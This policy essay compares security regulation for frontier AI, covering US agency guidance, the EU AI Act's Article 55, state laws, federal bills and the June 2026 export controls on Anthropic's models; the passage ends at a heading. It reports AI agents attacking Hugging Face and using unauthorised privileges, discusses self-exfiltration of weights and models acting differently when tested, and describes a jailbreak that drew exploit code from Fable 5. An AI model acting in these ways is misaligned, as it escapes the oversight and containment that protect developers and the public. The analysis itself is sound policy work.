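The agencies recommend scoring the severity of incidents, running drills, and giving outsiders a way to report harm. They also want company executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, as Derek Johnson of the trade publication CyberScoop reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

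In their introduction, NIST, NSA and CISA write that the incidents "highlight the importance of traditional cybersecurity principles and practices" and also "introduce novel considerations", which come mainly from the agents' autonomy and their skill at hacking. Both sides of the debate can find support in that sentence, but the references attached to the practices support extending existing security standards. Of the ten technical controls, eight cite an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and one cites NIST's existing guide to incident response. The tenth, which advises giving agents clear instructions about their task, has no such reference.

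But a reference to the old scheme shows where a practice fits, not that the scheme would have produced it. The warning about copies of weights cites two very general items, on understanding risk and on protecting networks from unauthorised use. An assessor working from those two items alone would probably not ask whether a model could copy itself to another machine. The agencies also had to coin a term, "SI control incident", for events in which the AI system causes the trouble instead of being its target. The existing framework could accommodate the new problems once people who understood AI had identified them, which is a good argument for adding overlays to the catalogue instead of leaving it as it is.

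### Guidance from allied governments and the UK code

Other governments have taken the same approach for organisations that use agents. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), Canada's edition of the guidance, has a section headed "AI security as part of cyber security", and the agencies strongly recommend that organisations fit agents into their existing security model.

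The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the organisation could stop doing the task. In another passage, which the AI company TinyFish highlighted, they advise users to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and evaluation methods mature, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The agencies thus accept that nobody can yet certify an agent as safe in the way an assessor certifies a server. A ministry that followed this advice closely could have an agent sort meeting requests but could not give it access to benefits files.

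In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI that also addresses developers. Its 13 principles cover everything from the design of a system to the disposal of old models and data. Under the code, developers should track and protect their models and other assets, test systems before release, and limit how much an attacker can learn by querying a model through its API. That spring, the European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, which later became a full European Standard, EN 304 223.

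The standard separates requirements, marked by the word "shall", from recommendations, marked by "should", and divides them among developers, operators and those who control the data. An auditor can therefore test a company against it. But the standard is voluntary, so its requirements bind only companies that claim to meet it or whose customers have put it in a contract. British or European authorities could base a legal duty on it instead of writing their own requirements.

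### Advice without penalties, and contracts that reach only suppliers

Developers can ignore the October practices without breaking the law. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force had insisted earlier that month that developers must disclose incidents immediately, yet the practices the agencies then published were voluntary. Voluntary standards still gain some force over time. Insurers can ask about them, and a court deciding whether a company was careless can consider what government experts had recommended. That pressure is weakest when the people harmed have no contract with the developer and may never learn which model caused the harm.

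Some of the companies a mandate would bind are asking for one. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to require developers, and the companies that host and deploy models, to secure the systems they control. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want measurable federal standards that also cover the environments in which companies train and test their models. A statute could make an overlay compulsory for every frontier developer, creating an AI law whose requirements concern cybersecurity. But the statute would have to define a frontier developer, just as an amended NIS2 would, and the position would lose the advantage of not needing new legislation.

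Contracts are enforceable but cover fewer companies, since developers that don't sell to the government can disregard them, as can most foreign companies. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's size to make its clauses an informal standard for the wider market. For model weights, there is a good technical reason to agree. If a developer sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public, a thief can take either copy, so strong protection for the government's copy does little good unless the company protects all of them.

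Section 1513 covers AI that the Pentagon has acquired and the components involved in developing it. It does not seem to cover a more powerful successor that is still in training and that the Pentagon has not bought, even though a thief may find that model more valuable. A company might protect the successor equally well because it uses the same servers, but the section does not require it to.

The claim that the agencies already exist also needs qualifying somewhat. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no part in the government's latest AI security project. The agency did help write the October practices less than two weeks later. Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that in December it called for tighter access controls after intrusions by AI agents across government and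 critical infrastructure. Cantwell and Rounds still think that NIST and the Commerce Department's AI centre (formerly CAISI, now CAISSI) need to hire more people who understand AI, cybersecurity and model evaluation.

### Who should check the labs?

The October practices include partnering with independent external auditors. Much of this work currently goes to small research organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models. According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on such little-known groups and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity or incident-response firms.

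The events of the summer partly support the critics. Cybersecurity experts said that the companies' test environments lacked technical controls and outside tools to monitor whether models used privileges they shouldn't have. Conventional security firms routinely look for such faults. If the main danger is a badly built sandbox, people who have spent their careers breaking into networks are better placed to find the flaws than people who study language models.

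The case for using AI specialists rests on the parts of an audit that go beyond the sandbox. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that companies now depend on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents work too quickly and in too many places for people to watch. An auditor must therefore judge whether one model would notice another's misconduct, and whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Penetration testing doesn't teach either skill, so it would make more sense for a security firm to examine the network and the sandbox while an AI evaluation group examines the model and its monitors.

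Changing the auditor would not solve a more serious problem, the developer's control over who examines its models and what they can disclose. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation, Painter testified, and OpenAI decides which outsiders may examine its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements let METR publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but restrict what it can say about the rest. A large security firm would presumably work under similar terms, and might be more reluctant than a nonprofit to offend a paying client. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) calls for independent oversight of frontier AI. Cantwell and Rounds would have CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy test models themselves, and would also give access to universities and qualified private evaluators.

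The federal authorisation process offers a partial remedy. The supplier may choose and pay the assessor, but the assessor must be accredited, and a government official sees the results and decides whether the system can run. A frontier developer's auditors could work on the same terms and send their reports to an official as well as to the company. They would need an agreed set of controls to test against, and NIST has not yet published one for agents or AI developers.

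## The view that AI needs its own security duties

NIS2 applies to companies based on their sector and size, and the Pentagon's clauses will apply through contracts. Supporters of AI-specific duties would base them on the model instead. Any company that trained a sufficiently powerful model would have to protect it, even if the company was small, had no government customers and was outside the sectors NIS2 covers. Models that could do more harm would need stronger protection.

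### Why developers spend too little on their own

The argument depends on who bears the losses from a theft. Suppose the Paris lab could buy a security measure for €5 million a year that lowers the yearly chance of someone stealing its weights from 3% to 1%. A theft would cost the lab €100 million in lost business. It would cost other people €2 billion, because the thief would use the model to break into hospitals and payment systems. On average the measure saves the lab €2 million a year (2% of €100 million), so its finance director would turn it down. It saves the lab and everyone else combined €42 million a year (2% of €2.1 billion), more than eight times its price. These figures are invented, but a gap like this appears whenever outsiders bear most of the harm.

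Lawsuits would close the gap if victims could make the lab pay. But a hospital would have to prove which model its attacker used and that the lab had been careless with it. Even then, a company with a turnover of €120 million could not pay €2 billion.

Developers' incentives to prevent model hijacking vary with who is harmed. A business whose agent leaks its mail after a prompt injection can switch to another developer, which gives the original developer a reason to fix the problem. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what he wanted and has no reason to complain, and the people he harms with the answer were probably never customers. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, makes the general case for steering labs' decisions towards the public interest.

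The right level of protection also depends on how much harm the model could do, and NIS2 doesn't expressly require developers to test for that. An AI law can require both the testing and the security, so that developers must protect a model more strongly if its test results are worrying.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI. Its Article 15 sets security requirements for systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU.

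The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Engineers estimate this figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data comes to 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or bring in one below it, according to METR's comparison of frontier AI laws.

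Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, including by attacking them in tests, to assess and reduce their systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The preamble suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data. It lists theft, accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures among the threats this protection should address. Circumvention would include jailbreaks, so the EU's lawmakers treated jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter, but in an AI law.

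If the Paris lab used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its model, Article 55 would apply to it regardless of whether it is a cloud service or a research organisation. Article 55 would also apply to the start-up with forty employees if it put a model trained with that much compute on the EU market. It is less clear whether the article covers a model that a developer trains only for its own use, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

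The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the Paris lab, the maximum is €15 million, compared with at least €10 million under NIS2. A recall would cost the lab far more, because nearly all its revenue comes from this one model.

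### The security goal in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not define "adequate", so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary code that would fill in the details. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

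A developer that signs the Code must set a security goal stating which kinds of attacker it will keep away from its weights. According to METR, the goal must at least cover insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The minimum therefore doesn't include foreign intelligence services, but a developer with a very capable model would find it hard to justify leaving them out.

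The Code counts the model itself as an insider. A developer has to guard against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place the developer doesn't control, and the Code suggests sandboxes as a defence. This makes sense for security engineers, because an agent that runs code inside the company already has an insider's access. But the security goal is to protect weights. If a model breaks into another company without copying its weights elsewhere, the developer's systemic risk duties fit the event better.

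The developer must then take measures that meet the goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists their main aims as closing vulnerabilities, keeping intruders out of the network, protecting unreleased weights and countering insiders. The Code is much more exact here than Article 21 of NIS2:

| Question about the weights | NIS2, Article 21 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the copies? | Manage assets | Keep a register of every copy and the device that holds it |
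| Who can read them? | Control access | Allow only the people and software that need access, and review the list regularly |
| How strong is the encryption? | Use it where appropriate | At least 256-bit security in storage and in transit |
| What protects them while the model runs? | Nothing specific | For example, confidential computing, in which the chip shields data from the machine's own administrators |
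| Who checks the staff? | Have a policy on staff security | Background checks on people who could reach the weights |

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and can phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. The Code's measures are therefore defaults, and a developer that departs from them has to explain what it did instead.

METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined, but it still has to satisfy Article 55 and show that its own methods are adequate. Even for signatories, keeping to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. The AI Office could therefore accept that a developer took every measure in the Code and still find its protection inadequate.

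### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow it closely. METR's comparison brings out the main differences:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
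|---|---|---|---|
| Main group covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Duty on weights | Publish and follow a plan that describes how the developer secures them | Same, in more detail | Same as California |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, by an independent auditor |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Similar to California's, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |
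| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |

All three also require developers to report certain incidents, with different deadlines.

The states' computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the Paris lab's model would miss it. The revenue condition matters more. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a model with 10^26 operations, but sold almost nothing, counts as a frontier developer in California. It must report serious incidents but does not have to publish a plan for securing its weights. A thief would gain as much from stealing this company's weights as from stealing a large company's, so the states have repeated one of NIS2's weaknesses by making a security duty depend on the size of the business.

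A practical defence of the revenue condition is that it spares university groups and young companies the cost of compliance. Few organisations can afford a training run of that size, and most of those that can will soon have large revenues. This defence was stronger when investors expected quick sales, and it is weak for a lab that deliberately keeps its best model to itself.

The fines are small compared with the revenue threshold at which the laws apply. For a developer that earns $500 million a year, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while Article 55 allows up to 3%. A developer that breaks several promises could owe several fines, and the publicity might cost it more than the fines. Still, avoiding a $1 million fine would not alone justify spending €5 million on a security measure.

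The state laws also do little about hijacked agents. They concern catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. A prompt injection that empties one company's mailbox is far below that threshold. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that developers can't manage the risks of AI alone and that regulation must also deal with the industries that use it. This is persuasive for agents, because a hospital decides which records its agent can open and the model's developer may never know.

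### Publishing a plan and meeting a standard

In the three states, a large developer writes its own security plan, called a frontier AI framework, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. Under a fixed standard, the government would instead decide what counts as secure, and a company would have to meet that standard whatever its own plan promised.

Penalizing developers for breaking their own security plans can put the developer with better security at greater legal risk. Suppose one developer writes that it protects its weights with industry-standard controls. Another writes that no more than 20 people can read its weights and that no server holding them can send out more than one gigabyte a day. If a twenty-first engineer gains access, the second developer has broken its plan and could owe $1 million, while the first could give 200 engineers access and argue that it had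 followed its plan. The second developer's lawyers will probably advise it to write a vaguer plan next year.

Company plans were already vague before these laws took effect. Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewers found in November that Anthropic described one set of its deployment safeguards as high-level outcomes, without measurable protocols. OpenAI's equivalent framework gave only illustrative examples of its safeguards, including security controls. Both companies' plans may have become more precise since California's law made such documents binding, although the law also gives the companies a reason to stay vague.

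New York's demand for more detail should help, and so should Illinois's audits. The auditor must know frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on what it finds. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it also sends to the state. But METR describes the audit as procedural. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its plan and published the reports that the law requires. It need not decide whether the models are safe, so a developer could pass by following a plan that promises only weak protection.

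Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait. In their view, SB 53 avoids both problems by letting AI companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards while requiring them to disclose evidence that the state can check. They call the law a "critical first step" and say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

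The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, also endorses compulsory transparency as a starting point, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track" (*Regulating the Frontier*, by John Bailey, 2026). A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause disagrees. These groups wrote in a September 2026 letter to the Senate that transparency will fall short without binding federal standards, and that the government, not the companies, should set them.

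Bailey's point about speed is strong for some AI rules, such as those on model testing, but much weaker for rules on weight security. Researchers keep changing how they test whether a model can help make a weapon, so a test fixed in law could soon be useless. Keeping few copies of the weights, restricting who can read them, encrypting them and limiting how fast data can leave a server were good practice years ago and will probably remain so. The Code already lists most of these measures without tying signatories to a particular product. Lawmakers could therefore set a minimum standard for weight security now and leave the methods for testing models more open.

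### Federal proposals that would go further

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill uses the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which relies on the sponsors' summary. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering, among other things, the cybersecurity of model weights. The very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards.

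Unlike the state laws, the bill would let an under secretary at the Commerce Department set rules on the minimum contents of a framework and license and oversee the verifiers. The effect of those rules would depend heavily on how they are written. Requiring each framework to describe the developer's access controls would change little, because the developer could still describe weak ones, whereas allowing only named staff to read the weights would set a fixed standard.

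The sponsors want uniform national rules to replace what they see as a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add provisions on containing models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In its letter, the coalition opposed giving up state laws in exchange for stronger federal rules. It asked Congress to set a strong minimum and let states add to it, which would keep Illinois's audits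 in place whatever the federal government decided about verifiers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that circulated in November, goes furthest towards a fixed standard. It would have NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

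The proposal borrows from two older systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into three categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach. The highest category is for facilities where an accident could seriously affect people outside the site. Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own rules on equipment and access. In both systems, an organisation can't decide for itself that a dangerous material needs only light protection. Under the proposal, if a test showed that the Paris lab's model could break into well-defended networks, the model would be placed on a high level and the lab would automatically have to apply the safeguards for that level.

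Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards match the risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. That would remove the problem METR faced at OpenAI, which chose its own examiner and limited what the examiner could publish. The plan would also hold defence contractors liable if they knowingly hid serious risks.

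The analogy with nuclear material is weak in one respect, because an inspector can weigh plutonium but has to infer what a model can do from tests. A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and better instructions or new tools may later reveal more. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The agencies would therefore need a margin for error, for example by placing a new model on a high security level until tests justify a lower one. They would also need to set the level early, because if a lab learns only after training that its model belongs on the top level, the weights may already have spent months on less secure servers.

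### Small models above and below the line

Every AI-specific law needs to say which models it covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a threshold based on computing power burdens relatively harmless models if it is too low and misses dangerous ones if it is too high. A very large model that only translates contracts could exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company could also stay well below that threshold by training a much smaller model to find software flaws using a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts more capable models.

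Computing power still has two advantages as a trigger for security duties. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can prepare the security in time, and an outsider can check the figure against the company's hardware and electricity bills. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but no one can measure it until the developer has trained the model.

Computing power and test results work better together. Regulators can use computing power to decide who has to test, and the results to decide how much protection a model needs. The EU comes closest to this, since Article 55 requires both evaluation and security, and the AI Office can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce adjust its threshold by rule, which is slower. None of these powers helps if the regulator doesn't know a small model exists, which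 is likely when a new company trains it quietly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have often blocked legislation, so a more refined rule may also be harder to pass.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can't secure its weights after publishing them, so both the Code and SB 53 limit their weight-security duties to unreleased weights. This can look inconsistent, because a leak and a deliberate release give anyone who wants to misuse the model the same access to it. If an employee of the Paris lab leaked the weights, the AI Office could ask whether the lab had protected them adequately, but if the lab's board published them, the duty to protect them would end.

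Defenders of AI-specific duties rightly point out that Article 55 also requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risk, including the risk from publishing a model. If the lab had found that its model could help people attack power grids, it would have had to justify the release. Guarding the weights until then keeps the decision open, because a leak would make the model available whatever the assessment found. General cybersecurity law has no comparable check, because a company that deliberately publishes its own file has not had a security incident. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats the matter as a gap in UK regulation, under the heading "Stronger safeguards for irreversible release".

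The answer works less well across borders. The Act may cover a developer outside the EU that posts its weights online for anyone to download, if it makes the model available in the EU, but a recall would not reach copies already downloaded. Strict duties on closed developers also do nothing about an equally capable open model.

The Code takes account of that last problem by exempting from its security commitment any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market, as METR (2025) explains in a sample framework for signatories. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is available for free. The test is harder to apply to a model that is worse than the best open one at most tasks but better at hacking. A cautious developer would keep guarding such a model.

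The exemption also limits how long protection lasts. If open models keep catching up as quickly as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated, a signatory's duty to guard a particular model will often lapse about a year after the model appears. That year can still be valuable if software makers use it to fix the flaws the model can find.

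## The view that model weights are a national security matter

A year's lead in finding software flaws could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. If it stole a model that finds unknown flaws, it could use them to break into ministries and power companies until the software makers found and fixed them. Supporters of national security control therefore compare the weights of such a model to a weapon design. They want the departments that protect military secrets to help protect the weights and to have a say in who gets access to the model.

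### The comparison with a weapon design

The comparison depends on what the best models can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) described the company's Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Uren's *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (2026) reports that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, had already helped Mozilla fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An attacker who found them first could probably have used some of them to break into millions of computers.

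US law already restricts some knowledge that private companies produce. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the design of a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment someone works it out, even in a private laboratory. Companies that hold classified defence information must admit government inspectors and vet the staff who see the information.

Another reason to involve the state is that the likely thief is a foreign government. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026) that China "will buy what it can and steal the rest". He was promoting a bill on access to AI chips, and his remark is a political judgement, not evidence of a particular theft. To defend itself against a foreign state, a company needs intelligence that only governments hold, such as an intercepted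 message showing that one of its engineers is taking bribes. A government can also threaten the other state with sanctions.

Some US politicians want to make that help routine. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a playbook of threats to advanced AI systems and defences against them. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House in June 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), and FedScoop reported on a Senate version. President Trump went further in a memorandum of June 5, 2026. He told the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI, and this work could include joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*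 (2026).

Unlike a weapon design, a model has many people with good reasons to use it. Mozilla, for example, needed Mythos Preview to repair its browser. But customers can use a model on the developer's servers without holding a copy of the weights. A government could therefore require very strong protection for the weights and leave the service open, though in June 2026 the US government did almost the reverse.

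### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of two of its models to any foreign person, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished in News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", which US law defines as giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees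 lost access too. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, foreign users could already get the same help from a model they could download.

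Anthropic's technical staff met officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees (quoted in Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards but was meant for the public, stayed offline.

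The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

### How a jailbreak led to a control on weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept Fable's users from Mythos's abilities. A foreign user who got past them would temporarily have had part of what a thief gets from stealing the weights. On that reasoning, a weakness to adversarial inputs became grounds for an export control, the kind of law a government would use to keep the weights in the country. Export control law thus covered two problems that engineers handle separately, and the department in charge was neither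 a cybersecurity agency nor an AI regulator.

The reasoning has some merit, but a jailbreak usually does much less damage than a theft, because the model still runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it had a fix for the Amazon technique in under three weeks.

The more a jailbreak unlocks, the more it resembles theft of the weights. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one forbidden thing, while a universal one gets it to do a whole class of them. An easy universal jailbreak that the developer had not noticed would be close to giving away the model without its safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, and the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work.

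Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, according to Anthropic's evidence. Outsiders need to check a scale written by the companies it applies to, but officials without any scale have to treat every jailbreak as a possible emergency. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the June standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

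### A letter to one company and a rule for all

Lutnick appears to have sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Four House members, two from each party, set out the likely legal basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The regulation they cited is meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of a few countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices.

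The members asked what evidence showed a risk of use by military intelligence, and whether other models with the same abilities remained unrestricted. They also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology. If a letter can replace that process, companies can't comment on a rule before they have to obey it.

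The United States once had a general rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted companies based in the United States and close allies, and it did not apply to published weights. A developer could tell from its own records whether it was covered. The rule controlled copies of the weights, so a customer in Brazil could still use a model running on an American server.

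The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The administration objected that the rule burdened companies and that its ranking of countries had caused offence abroad. When the Amazon report arrived a year later, the Commerce Department had no working rule on weights and relied on a letter.

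Mills calls that letter the first direct use of US export controls on model weights, which is slightly misleading because the order applied even if no weights left Anthropic's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) was more precise in saying that Lutnick had stretched laws on the transfer of technology to cover "the mere usage" of a model. The abandoned rule was easier to defend on this point, since sending someone a file is plainly a transfer.

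### Voluntary and mandatory review by the NSA

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that appeared to take a lighter approach. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make these examinations compulsory.

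| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed June 2, 2026 | Introduced September 18, 2026 |
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for the most powerful models |
| Access | Up to 30 days, before other trusted partners receive the model | Full access for the NSA before release |
| Dangers examined | Advanced cyber capabilities | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
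| Who decides which models count | The NSA's director, using a classified test | Congress would set the scope in the bill |

The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but that clause limits only what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models. Another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including export law. Lutnick's letter was therefore compatible with the order's wording, though companies could reasonably have expected something different.

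The voluntary part soon looked less voluntary as well. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The request would have been hard to refuse, since Anthropic had just lost two products in one evening. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode made government approval a regular practice.

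Gottheimer objected that the order "lacks real teeth" and that other developers might not be as cooperative as Anthropic had been over Mythos (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service also sees a potential gap if major developers decline to take part. A mandatory review would close that gap and apply the same test to every company. Two days after the bill was introduced, Mills reported that neither it nor several rival proposals had reached a floor vote.

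Neither scheme deals directly with theft. As Mills describes the bill, the NSA would examine what a model can do. This would help in deciding how well to guard the model, but the bill would not itself limit how many people the developer lets read the weights. A review can also add to the risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that a collection of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The executive order addresses this by subjecting the government's access to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, which the agencies still have to work out with developers.

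### Models that anyone can download

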